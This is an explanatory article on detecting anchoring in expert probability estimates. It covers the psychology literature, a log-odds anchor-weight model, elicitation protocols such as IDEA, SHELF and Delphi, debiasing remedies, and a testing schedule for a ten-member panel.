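# Detecting anchoring in expert probability estimates

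## What anchoring is, and why else a panel's estimates might agree

Anchoring occurs when a person's numerical estimate shifts towards a number they saw or thought of beforehand by more than the information in that number justifies. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge questions. It also matters when a small group of specialists is asked for the probability of an event that has no useful track record. Their answers may be the only evidence anyone has, and readers naturally take agreement among them as a sign that the number is sound.

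Suppose ten experts answer such a question separately and give 12, 15, 15, 15, 20, 20, 20, 25, 30 and 30 per cent. The median is 20 per cent, and no answer is very far from it. Suppose also that all ten have read a well-known report that put the figure at 10 per cent a year earlier. Their answers could be this close because each expert weighed the matter alone and reached a similar figure. The same answers could also result if each expert started from the published 10 per cent and moved up a little, in which case the reader has something closer to one opinion than to ten.

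### Terms and units

Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as numbers. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains that it commonly involves an expert, who knows the subject, and an analyst, who runs the process and turns the expert's knowledge into probabilities. The paper is about statistical models, but the roles are the same in forecasting. A panel is the group of experts whose estimates the analyst collects, here usually five to twenty people. The analyst can put a number into the experts' heads before they have thought about the question by including a worked example in the instructions, listing answer options or reminding them of last year's result.

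A reference value, or anchor, is a number that people have seen or thought of before answering and that may pull their answers towards it. The published 10 per cent is an example. A reference value is informative if it carries real evidence about the question. Moving towards an informative value can be sensible, so the word "anchoring" covers only movement beyond what the evidence supports.

Raw percentages are awkward for measuring such movements. The step from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the chance of the event, the step from 50 to 51 per cent barely alters it, and both are one percentage point. The log-odds of a probability *p*, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), put the two on a fairer footing. On this scale 50 per cent sits at 0, 20 per cent at −1.39, 10 per cent at −2.20 and 1 per cent at −4.60. The step from 1 to 2 per cent then measures 0.70, and the step from 50 to 51 per cent measures 0.04. (Answers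 of exactly 0 or 100 per cent have no log-odds, and the analyst needs a rule for them before the answers come in.)

Spread is how much the panel's estimates differ, measured as the standard deviation of their log-odds. It is about 0.4 for the ten answers above, so one standard deviation either side of 20 per cent runs from roughly 14 to 27 per cent.

### The wheel experiment and its explanations

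The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants, having fixed it to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Participants had no good reason to think the number on the wheel was informative about the United Nations, so the whole 20-point gap is anchoring. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, uses these figures to introduce the two-step procedure that became standard, a comparison followed by an estimate.

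Two explanations have dominated since. Tversky and Kahneman's is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Because a range of values seems plausible, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor. The rival explanation is selective recall, known in the literature as selective accessibility. On this account, asking whether the answer could be 65 makes people search their memory for facts that fit 65, and those facts are still uppermost in their minds when they give their own estimate.

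Neither explanation is well supported. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and did not find the predicted effect in any of them. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either half or twice the true length. The anchors had a strong effect, with estimates averaging about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones. A two-minute limit cut the typical time spent by more than half but did not make the effect significantly larger. Participants under the limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others, which weakens this test, but the other three studies used different tasks and limits and had similar results.

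Röseler and colleagues also think that earlier failed replications have already falsified selective accessibility. But in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use eye movements during estimation to argue that both processes are real.

This dispute affects how to read the written reasons that experts give for their forecasts. If selective recall is right, an anchored expert's reasons will lean towards the anchor along with the estimate, so a well-argued rationale is poor evidence of independence. If people instead stop adjusting too soon, their reasons may be sound but support a different number from the one they gave. While the theory is unsettled, it seems unwise to rule out anchoring because an expert's reasons are good.

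### How large the effect is, and where it fails

The evidence that anchoring happens is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why it happens. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten) pooled 2,601 effect sizes from the literature, 1,280 of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), which is large by the standards of psychology. It stayed large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) collected 88,914 individual estimates by 21,359 people from 96 published and unpublished studies. It found no difference in effect size between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered studies and the rest.

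This average conceals large differences between studies. Schley and Weingarten estimate that almost 94 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling. *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (McShane, Tackett and colleagues, 2018) cites two surveys of psychological meta-analyses in which the median share was 71 and 74 per cent. Some of the variation in anchoring results comes from the variety of tasks. But McShane and colleagues also describe the Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories used identical materials, including an anchoring task. Across the fourteen effects that the project confirmed, real differences between laboratories still accounted for 40 per cent of the variation on average. The average effect in the literature therefore may not hold for a particular panel and question.

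Schley and Weingarten found reduced or null anchoring effects for numbers that merely appear nearby without any comparison, for numbers on a different dimension from the answer (such as a weight before a question about a date), and for numbers that people know to be random. The evidence is especially weak for the claim that a number in the background is enough to cause anchoring. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) rejects that claim, as did David Shanks and colleagues in a separate meta-analysis with new experiments. A figure that experts compare with the probability they are estimating is therefore a much greater concern than a page number on the questionnaire.

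The effect also depends on how people respond. In the 2025 studies by Röseler and colleagues, it was strong when participants typed a number but largely vanished when they marked a visual scale or chose between two options. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept for goods, reports a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments.

Most of these comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* provides firmer evidence because it reports a preregistered experiment, with 1,968 participants, designed to test the moderators more directly. Extreme anchors and mental load strengthened the effect, while less informative anchors and attempts at debiasing weakened it. Incentives made little or no difference, although Schley and Weingarten's review had suggested that they help.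 The results fitted adjustment better than selective recall as an explanation of anchoring.

### Experts

Expertise gives only limited protection against anchoring, and the evidence is mixed. Röseler and colleagues, introducing their dataset, say that experts anchor too, and cite well-known experiments on judges passing sentence and professionals valuing houses. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a review of about thirty years of experiments on legal decisions, which concluded that people setting damages or prison terms anchor on salient numbers. But people in the metastudy who felt they knew more about the subject anchored less, and *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of Schley and Weingarten's review, also lists knowledge as something that reduces the effect.

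Mayer, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, notes that earlier studies had found weaker, similar and stronger anchoring in experts than in novices. She therefore manipulated expertise before a perceptual estimation task, and concluded that it reduces susceptibility. This is a cleaner design than comparing professionals with students, who differ in much besides knowledge. However, expertise at a perceptual task is knowledge of exactly what the participants then estimate. Specialists who forecast a new kind of event know the field but have usually never found out whether a similar forecast was right, so it is at least doubtful that the protection extends to them.

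An organiser also can't easily screen out the people who anchor most. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) used 41 studies, in which 9,825 people had each answered several anchoring questions, to test whether those who stayed close to the anchor on one question also did so on others. The average correlation was about 0.13. Susceptibility seems to depend far more on the question and the occasion than on the person.

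### When it is right to move towards the number

An expert who reads a careful published estimate and shifts towards it may be doing what a good forecaster should. How far the expert should shift depends on how good the estimate is compared with their own judgement.

A small calculation makes this definite. Let *s* be the typical error of the expert's own estimate in log-odds, and *r* the typical error of the reference value. (This *s* is one person's uncertainty, and has nothing to do with the spread of the panel.) If the two errors are independent and neither source leans systematically high or low, the most accurate blend gives the reference value a weight of

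*s*² / (*s*² + *r*²).

With *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 1.6, the reference value is half as precise as the expert and should get a weight of 0.64/3.20 = 0.2. The weight should be 0.5 if the two are equally precise, and zero for the wheel of fortune. An expert who gives a weight of 0.5 to a number that should get 0.2 has anchored, and the excess is 0.3.

The assumption of independent errors tends to fail in practice. Experts who have read a published forecast have often also read the studies behind it, so their own estimates already contain that evidence. If they then move towards the forecast, they count the same studies twice. The justified weight is therefore lower than the formula gives, sometimes close to zero. Numbers supplied by the analyst create the opposite complication, because respondents can reasonably treat them as hints. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a thing is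 more or less than 65 usually has a reason for mentioning 65. This may be part of why openly random numbers have weaker effects in the meta-analysis, though people still seem to discount worthless anchors too little.

### Other reasons for agreement

Even a panel that no reference value has touched may produce estimates that lie close together, and for quite ordinary reasons.

The most legitimate of these other reasons for agreement is shared evidence. Experts in one field read the same papers, and if the papers clearly support an estimate of about 20 per cent, careful readers will say about 20 per cent. Their agreement is based on evidence, but it is worth less than the agreement of ten independent experts, because misleading papers would mislead them all. The usual measure of this is the effective number of experts, which is the number of independent experts who would provide as much information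 as the actual panel. If the errors of *n* equally good experts all correlate with one another at ρ, the effective number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8. ρ cannot be estimated from the spread of a single set of answers, because an error that all ten experts share moves every estimate by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

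Herding occurs when panel members move their estimates towards one another's. It resembles anchoring, but the influence comes from inside the group. An outside reference value pulls the panel's median towards itself, whereas herding draws in the outliers and may leave the median roughly where it was, unless the others follow one confident early speaker. Protocols that hide members' answers from one another prevent herding during the elicitation, but members may already have influenced one another in earlier conversations.

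Rounding can also make estimates agree, because few people report a figure like 11.3 per cent. If ten experts privately hold values scattered between 7.5 and 12.5 per cent, and each rounds to the nearest multiple of five, all ten will report 10 per cent. Their private values span almost 0.6 in log-odds, but their reported values have no spread. The effect is greatest for small probabilities, where familiar numbers are sparse relative to the differences that matter.

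The wording of the question can also make estimates agree. Every member answers the same question, so a strict definition of the event will lower all their estimates, and a loose one will raise them. Readers may then mistake a shared reading of one clause for a shared view of the world. Wording can also cause anchoring when the question includes a number. In a question about "a disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of the population", the 10 per cent describes the death toll, but it may pull members' probability estimates toward 10 per cent.

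Finally, the organiser may have picked people who already thought alike. This is seldom deliberate. For example, someone invites three colleagues, each recommends two more, and the whole panel ends up coming from one school of thought. The members' private estimates were close before anyone asked for them, so their agreement is sincere. But it reflects who was invited, and a panel drawn from elsewhere might have agreed just as firmly on a different figure.

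Several of these causes can operate at once. A like-minded panel that has read the same papers and rounds to the nearest five percentage points may also have had last year's figure of 10 per cent in mind.

### The anchor-weight model

A simple model shows why the ten answers cannot settle the matter by themselves. Let *x* be an expert's private estimate, meaning the one that he or she would have given without the reference value, and let *a* be the reference value, both in log-odds. The reported estimate *y* is then

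*y* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wa* + noise.

The anchor weight *w* is the share of the estimate that comes from the reference value. At *w* = 0 the reference value has no influence, and at *w* = 1 the expert repeats it. The noise is whatever would make the same person answer a little differently on another day. Because *w* measures the reference value's total influence, whether reasonable or not, anchoring in the strict sense is only the part of *w* above the justified weight.

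If all members of a panel share the same *w* and *a*, the centre of their reported estimates lies a fraction *w* of the way from the private centre to the reference value. Leaving noise aside, the reported spread is (1 − *w*) times the private spread. A reported spread of 0.4 can therefore come from a private spread of 0.8 with an anchor weight of 0.5, or from a private spread of 0.4 with an anchor weight of zero.

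The ten experts fit both descriptions. With *w* = 0, they believe about what they said: 20 per cent, with one standard deviation running from 14 to 27. With *w* = 0.5 and the published 10 per cent as reference value, their private median is

(−1.39 − 0.5 × −2.20) / 0.5 ≈ −0.58,

or about 36 per cent, and with a spread of 0.8 one standard deviation now runs from 20 to 56 per cent. Somebody who must decide whether to prepare for the event could well act differently on these two pictures. The answers offer no way to choose between them, and the same goes for every other *w* below 1, since each has some private median and private spread that reproduce the reported ones exactly. There are three unknowns and two observed quantities. Asking more experts the same question under the same conditions would pin down the two observed quantities more precisely and leave the third unknown where it was.

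Laboratory experiments can give only a rough guide to the value of *w*. In the wheel experiment, the answers differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, a ratio of 0.36 (this ratio is called the anchoring index, and on the log-odds scale it is 0.32). Teovanović asked 236 students 24 general-knowledge questions, then asked the same questions again after a comparison with a number 20 to 80 per cent above or below each student's own first answer. Dividing the average change in the answers by the distance to the anchor gives weights of a little over 0.5 for anchors up to 60 per cent above the first answer, and between about 0.3 and 0.4 for anchors below it. Schley and Weingarten's 0.825 does not give a value of *w*, because it measures the gap between groups in standard deviations, and that gap also depends on how far apart the anchors are and how much people's answers differ anyway.

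Teovanović's data also show where the model is too simple. Movement levelled off between the 60 and 80 per cent distances, so *w* is lower for a distant anchor than for a near one, and a value estimated at one distance may not hold at another. Only 55 per cent of the first answers moved towards the anchor. An average weight of 0.5 may therefore come from a panel in which everyone moves halfway, or from one in which half the members copy the reference value and the others ignore it. Copying should produce a cluster of answers exactly at the reference value, but published figures are usually round numbers, and rounding produces the same cluster.

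### What each explanation predicts

To tell the explanations apart, the analyst has to change something and see whether the estimates change with it. The analyst can give some experts a different reference value, give them none, or put the question in another form, such as by asking for the year in which the probability reaches 50 per cent instead of the probability by a given year. The table shows what should happen under each explanation if it were the only one at work and everything else stayed the same.

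The middle column can mislead, because an analyst can remove a reference value from the questionnaire but not from the experts' memories. If all ten experts remember the published 10 per cent, deleting it from the briefing may not change their estimates, even when the anchoring is severe. Shared evidence and the selection of like-minded experts have the same entries in every column, so changing the numbers or the wording will not distinguish them. To do that, the analyst would have to recruit different people who have seen the same evidence.

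| Why the estimates agree | A different reference value | No reference value | Another form of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates follow the new value, even one that carries no information | Spread widens and the median moves away from the old value | Agreement shifts or breaks up if the new form no longer brings the number to mind |
| Reasonable use of an informative value | Estimates follow only as far as the evidence behind the new value warrants; a random number moves nobody | Spread widens, because the experts have lost real evidence | Answers to equivalent questions stay consistent |
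| Shared evidence | No change | No change | Answers stay close together and consistent |
| Herding | Little change while members can see one another's answers | Little change; spread widens only when the answers are hidden | Members converge again, perhaps on a figure inconsistent with the old one |
| Rounding | No change | No change | Clusters move to whatever numbers are familiar in the new units |
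| Question wording | No change while the wording stays the same | No change while the wording stays the same | The whole panel shifts together; estimates stay close within each wording |
| Selection of like-minded members | No change | No change | Answers stay close together and consistent |

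## Setting up the questions and the panel

An analyst who wants to know whether a panel has anchored has to plan the test before anyone answers. The most useful evidence comes from experts who have not yet read the briefing or heard one another's views, and experts can't deliberately forget a number they have already seen or heard.

Three published procedures already cover much of this setup. The first is IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives detailed instructions for it and traces it to the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, leads a group from separate judgements to a consensus. Delphi collects answers in repeated rounds and shows members a summary of the group's answers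 between rounds. All three are designed to produce good estimates, so an analyst who also wants to test for anchoring must add a few steps.

### Listing the candidate reference values

The analyst begins by writing down every number that might pull the answers. The list has to exist before the first answer arrives, because almost any result looks anchored to someone who can pick the anchor afterwards. If 5, 10, 20, 33 and 50 per cent all count as candidates, every median between 5 and 50 per cent lies within a factor of one and a half of one of them. So the analyst should also mark the one or two candidates that the tests will use. The usual places to look are these:

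- Figures in the briefing. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor on background information, even on irrelevant quantities in it.
- Published forecasts, such as the 10 per cent in the example of the ten experts, and the results of any earlier round with the same panel.
- Trend lines. A chart invites readers to extend it, and the extended line yields a number that nobody printed. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe a study in which clinicians estimated the long-term survival of cancer patients after a new therapy. A web application displayed the survival curve from a shorter study next to their estimates. That curve was real evidence, so some movement towards it was reasonable, but it belongs on the list.
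- Thresholds in the question itself, such as a share of the population or a number of deaths.
- The response scale, including its end points, the starting position of a slider, the answer options, and the choice between percentages and odds. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe a tendency to spread probability evenly over whatever categories the form offers. With four categories, that tendency makes 25 per cent a reference value.
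- Members' own earlier statements. An expert who told a newspaper "about 15 per cent" last year remembers the figure, and may also feel obliged to stand by it.
- Anything the facilitator (the person who runs the sessions) says by way of example. Falconer and colleagues point out that an expert may simply adjust a value that the facilitator has mentioned.

The analyst notes each number's source, the evidence behind it and which members have probably seen it. The analyst can then remove some of the numbers. An empty box can replace a slider, and a definition may work just as well without a percentage. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back the background information until after the first round, so that experts start from their own reasoning and sources. They also advise teams new to elicitation to have an experienced person check the questions for unintended bias.

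### Recording what each member has already seen

Published forecasts are harder to remove, since the experts may have read them long ago. The analyst therefore needs a record of which forecasts each expert has read. This is awkward to collect, because a question such as "Have you seen the report that gave 10 per cent?" reveals the number to experts who had not seen it.

Splitting the record in two avoids most of this problem. When members join, they send a list of what they have read on the subject, by title only. After their last private answer, they write down any figures they remember from those works. They may most easily recall figures that resemble the answers they have just given. The reading list is less open to this bias because members send it before they answer.

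This record is more useful if the members differ. IDEA already calls for a diverse group, partly because Burgman and colleagues found in 2011 that nobody could tell in advance which conservation experts would be reliable. Including a few specialists who have not read the best-known forecast helps test for anchoring. If their estimates are close to those of the members who have read it, the forecast is less likely to explain the agreement. This comparison is suggestive at most, since experts who missed a famous report probably differ from the others in other ways too.

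### Fixing the tests, scale and cut-offs

With ten answers, small decisions about the analysis, such as how to treat zeros, can change the result. Suppose the expert who said 12 per cent in the earlier example had said 0 instead. The analyst must replace the 0 with a small number before taking log-odds. The panel's spread, originally 0.4, becomes about 1.3 if the analyst substitutes 0.5 per cent and about 2.0 if the analyst substitutes 0.05 per cent. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can make the panel look more or less scattered.

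A short dated document, written before the first session, should therefore settle at least:

- which question is the main one, and which reference values the tests concern;
- the scale (log-odds here) and the rule for answers of 0 and 100 per cent;
- which round of answers each test uses;
- how large a shift, or how small a spread, will count as a sign of anchoring;
- what happens to missing or contradictory answers.

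Contradictory answers are common enough to plan for. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public for a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate. About 75 per cent of the sets were complete and in the right order in the first two experiments, and 89 per cent in a third, which added reminders among other changes. A panel of ten is too small to discard the faulty sets, as a large survey can, so the form should check the order immediately and ask the expert to correct any mistake.

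### Private first answers

Each member then answers alone and writes down the reasons. IDEA, SHELF and Delphi all begin with individual answers of some kind. In *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, Hemming makes both rounds of estimates anonymous. For this purpose, members need to be anonymous only to each other. The analyst should keep a code that links each person's answers across sessions, because without it nobody can compare an expert's second answer with the first.

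These first answers are the most valuable data the panel will produce, because they are the only ones free of herding within the elicitation. Organisers tend to overwrite them once members have revised their estimates, since the originals then look like drafts. The analyst should store them where nobody can edit them, and do the same with the written reasons, which show which sources the expert used and sometimes the starting number ("a bit above the report's figure").

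In IDEA, experts answer three questions about the probability of a single event, in a fixed order: the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and then the best guess. Hemming and colleagues chose words such as "plausible" and "realistic" to discourage useless limits of 0 and 1. They say that putting the extremes first makes experts consider evidence for unusually low and high values, and keeps them from anchoring on a best guess they have not yet made. In SHELF, experts also give the bounds first. Alhussain and Oakley, whose method is available in the SHELF software, add in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances* (2017) that two bounds may weaken anchoring because an expert cannot start from both at once.

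The evidence for this order is thin. Mandel and colleagues tested it in three experiments with 550 participants after exclusions. Half the participants gave a best estimate and then an interval, and the other half did the reverse. All the questions had percentages as answers, such as the share of a person's bones that are in the head. Best estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on average when they came last, and by about 22 when they came first. Only one of nine tests was statistically significant, though the pooled difference was (0.285 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). The order had no detectable effect on the width of the intervals. Participants saw no outside reference value, so the experiments can't show whether stating extremes first protects against anchoring on one.

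If people anchor on their own best guess, giving it first should make their ranges narrower. *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, 2011) cites one study from 2008 that found narrower ranges and several others that found wider ones. In the paper's own experiment, 307 psychology students answered questions on football and general knowledge. Some gave a best guess and then a range, and the rest gave only a range. The ranges were roughly 40 to 80 per cent wider after a best guess, depending on the questionnaire and on how much the students knew.

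Bruza and colleagues suspect that round numbers are responsible. A student who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200. If the same student first gives 100 as a best guess, they can't reuse it as the lower end of the range, so the range becomes 0 to 200. As with rounding in general, this would matter most for small probabilities. However, the study compared giving a best guess with giving none, so it didn't test the order of the questions.

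Hanea, Hemming and Nane reviewed the evidence behind common choices in elicitation and call for well-powered, replicable experiments to fill the gaps. Whether asking for the extremes first reduces anchoring looks like one of those gaps. Asking in that order is still sensible, because the analyst needs the lowest and highest values anyway, the order adds no work, and it may help a little. But a panel that used it may still have anchored, and the width of an expert's range is weak evidence of whether the best guess acted as an anchor. The extremes can also become anchors if experts settle on the midpoint between them, which the analyst can easily check afterwards from the three numbers.

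### Showing the answers and taking a second round

Members should see each other's answers only after their private answers have been securely recorded. The three procedures handle this stage differently, and each can introduce a new reference value.

In IDEA, members see their estimates alongside everyone else's and discuss them with a facilitator. They then give a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clarify the wording, test the reasoning and share evidence, and members don't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy. This supports holding a second round, but an expert may have changed their estimate because of a new argument, the group's average on the screen, or the briefing that arrived at the same time. The analyst can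 partly separate these influences by asking each member what prompted any change.

SHELF is harder to test for anchoring. As Soares and colleagues describe it, each expert first works one to one with the facilitator. The group then meets, usually in person, and looks for a consensus. If none emerges, members consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. The result is a single judgement with no spread to test, so testing is possible only if someone kept the individual judgements.

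In SHELF, the facilitator also has more chances to supply a number. In the method that Alhussain and Oakley describe, the facilitator fits a curve to the expert's answers and shows it for approval, and an expert may accept a curve that is only close to what they believe. The facilitator can also help by suggesting a way to divide a population that would seem very unlikely to the expert, such as 2 per cent in one interval and 48 per cent in the next. Alhussain and Oakley warn that such examples can anchor the expert. In the group meeting, the first figure that anyone proposes for the consensus could also anchor the experts.

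Delphi members communicate only through the summaries. This keeps a confident speaker from dominating, but it makes the group's median the most prominent number in every round after the first. Soares and colleagues report that organisers have defined consensus as anything from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. If an organiser keeps running rounds until 80 per cent of members agree, readers can learn nothing from the closeness of the final answers, because agreement was the condition for stopping. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this by fixing the number of rounds in advance, setting no target for consensus and combining the individual answers mathematically. In one application, three melanoma specialists gave their probabilities, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revised once. The organisers then averaged the results.

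When a panel's independence is in question, IDEA or the Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi is a better starting point than SHELF, because both end with individual answers. SHELF can also work if the facilitator records the experts' private judgements before the meeting.

### Watching for bias during a session

A facilitator who sits with an expert can sometimes notice bias as it happens. Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw set out a programme for this in *A Flexible Six-Step Program for Defining and Handling Bias in Knowledge Elicitation* (1990). The team first predicts which biases the planned session is likely to produce, redesigns the session to make them less likely, and tells the experts about them. During the session, the facilitator watches for signs of each bias and makes adjustments. Afterwards, the team analyses the answers for any remaining bias.

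In this programme, experts show signs of anchoring when they never revise a first impression despite new information from colleagues or elsewhere. A facilitator might also notice an expert adjusting the first figure slightly when the new information seems to call for a new estimate from scratch.

Both signs are ambiguous, because the expert may have judged correctly that the new information was weak. They also concern an expert's attachment to his or her own first answer, so they would not reveal that all ten members had started from the same published 10 per cent. To detect that, the facilitator has to listen for the number itself and note whether each mention comes before or after the estimate. These notes help in interpreting the tests but are too subjective to replace them. If the facilitator challenges only some experts on the spot, the panel's answers no longer come from the same procedure,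 so any challenge should wait until the private answer has been recorded.

### Which remedies work

It would be simpler to prevent anchoring than to detect it. *Multiple anchors and the MOLE* (Clausen and Welsh, 2018) reports the most direct test of a tool for preventing it. MOLE (More-Or-Less Elicitation) is a computer program that infers an estimate from the user's comparisons instead of asking for one. It shows two random values from a wide range, and the user moves a slider to show which is closer to the truth and how confident they are. After ten such pairs, the program averages the estimates that the choices imply. For example, if a user is 90 per cent confident that the answer is closer to 100 than to 200, the estimate for that pair is 110.

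Clausen and Welsh had 62 people predict the scores of Australian football teams. Before each prediction, participants said whether the team would score more or less than an anchor of 20, 90, 160, 230 or 300. Everyone made five predictions directly and five with MOLE. The direct predictions correlated with the anchors at 0.27, and the MOLE predictions at 0.02. The direct method asked for a minimum and a maximum along with the best estimate, so giving a range was not enough to remove the anchor's effect.

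MOLE did not make the predictions more accurate overall. They were off by 46.3 points on average, against 39.9 for the direct ones, although they tracked the differences between actual scores somewhat better (an average correlation of 0.17, against 0.02). Part of the reason may be that the program places each estimate between the two random values on the screen. With a range of 0 to 300, someone certain that a team would score nothing would still get an estimate of 100, on average, from the first pair, so the range in effect becomes a reference value. Later pairs are more accurate, because the program cuts the range when a user is fully confident, but the first estimates stay in the average. The problem would be serious for unlikely events, because on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent the first pair would give about 33 per cent for something the expert considers almost impossible. MOLE might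 work better for such events on a log-odds scale, but that would need its own test.

Considering the opposite is much simpler. The expert supposes that a figure is wrong and looks for reasons why. Clausen and Welsh cite two earlier studies in which considering alternative or contradictory information reduced anchoring. Mandel and colleagues describe a related experiment by Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in which people gave one estimate, imagined that it was wrong, and gave another. The average of the two was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without that instruction. The result is encouraging, but the experiment measured accuracy, not the influence of an outside number. A milder version includes the alternative in the question. Williams and Mandel (2007) found that people judged probabilities more accurately when the question named both outcomes, as in "How likely is it that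 this will happen rather than not happen?" An analyst can easily adopt that wording.

Warnings offer limited protection against anchoring. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996) that people had difficulty avoiding it even after being warned. A warning that names the suspected figure also reminds everyone of it, and some experts may then deliberately move away from it. The figure would still influence their answers, but make them wrong in the other direction. If the analyst wants to warn the panel, the safest form is a general sentence that every member reads.

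There is also little reason to pay for accuracy, allow more time or screen out susceptible people, because the results for incentives, time limits and individual susceptibility are weak.

Considering the opposite is therefore the best candidate for a small panel, and it belongs after the first private answers. If the analyst uses it earlier, the tests can detect only the anchoring that remains, and the original amount will be unknown.

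### A schedule for a panel of ten

The schedule below provides data for three kinds of test: giving members different reference values, checking whether their estimates are too close together, and asking the same question again. It has one main question and five companion questions on the same subject. No well-known figure exists for the companion questions, so the answers to them show how much the ten members disagree when they have no obvious number to anchor on.

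| Week | What happens | What the analyst gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The analyst lists the reference values, writes the questions and dates the plan for the tests. Members send their reading lists. | A fixed plan, and a record of reading that mentions no figures |
| 4 | On a group call, members discuss what the questions mean and try practice questions on another subject. Nobody mentions a forecast. | Fewer differences that come only from wording |
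| 5 | First session, each member alone. Six questions: lowest, highest, best guess, reasons. | Private answers, for testing whether they are too close together |
| 8 | Second session, each member alone. The same six questions, without sight of the earlier answers; the main question in another form; six new questions, each following a high or a low number that the analyst has drawn at random. Members then note the figures they remember and anything new they have read. | Within-person noise, the effect of the question form, and this panel's response to reference values |
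| 9 | Members receive the briefing and one another's anonymous answers and reasons, consider why their own answer might be wrong, and discuss. | A record of which arguments members found convincing |
| 10 | Each member gives a second private estimate of the main question. | The movement since the first round |

In the second session, members answer the repeated questions before they see the random numbers, so that the numbers cannot affect those answers. They recall published figures last for the same reason. The repeated questions must also come before the discussion, because the discussion gives members new evidence, and a change in their estimates is then no longer noise. For each of the six new questions, five members see the high number and five see the low one, and each member sees three of each.

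The longest session here has 13 questions, which is within the maximum of 15 to 20 that Hemming and colleagues advise for a day of face-to-face work. They allow two to six weeks for the elicitation and two weeks to four months for preparation, so three weeks of preparation is possible only if the questions are already fairly clear.

If an expert will agree to only one private session, the analyst can ask the six questions first, then the six with random numbers, and skip the repeats. If even that is too much, the private answers to the main question and its companions are the most important to keep, because the analyst can give random numbers to other experts later but can collect this panel's first answers only once.

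## Testing by giving people different reference values

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence of anchoring. The analyst randomly assigns each expert to see either a high number or a low one. The experts all keep the evidence they already had, so only the number differs between the groups. Randomization also spreads optimists and followers of each school of thought across both groups, without the analyst having to identify them. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the number caused the difference.

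Nobody can randomise what the experts read last year, though, so the random numbers are paired with new questions, as in the second session of the schedule for ten members. The answers show how strongly a supplied number influences this panel's estimates.

### The anchoring index

The usual measure of anchoring comes from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995). Its design appears in *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which reruns classic experiments with language models as participants. In the original, 53 students at Berkeley first estimated 15 uncertain quantities without an anchor. For each quantity, the 15th percentile of this calibration group's estimates became the low anchor and the 85th percentile became the high one. Another 103 students then said whether each quantity was higher or lower than an anchor and gave their own estimates,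 which moved significantly towards the anchors.

The anchoring index is

(median answer of the high group − median answer of the low group) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Under the anchor-weight model, this ratio estimates *w*. Random assignment gives both groups the same private centre, *m*, apart from chance differences. If the high and low anchors are *a*ₕ and *a*ₗ, the high group's answers centre on (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*ₕ and the low group's on (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*ₗ. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *m* and leaves *w*(*a*ₕ − *a*ₗ), and dividing by *a*ₕ − *a*ₗ gives *w*. The answers and anchors should both be in log-odds. The method also assumes that *w* is the same for both anchors, which is often untrue.

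Percentile anchors also let researchers check whether the anchor influences answers to the comparison question. The high anchor is set so that 15 per cent of the calibration group's estimates lie above it. If clearly more than 15 per cent of the people who see that anchor say the true value is higher, the anchor has already influenced their answers. Jacowitz and Kahneman report such a bias.

### Experiments on probabilities

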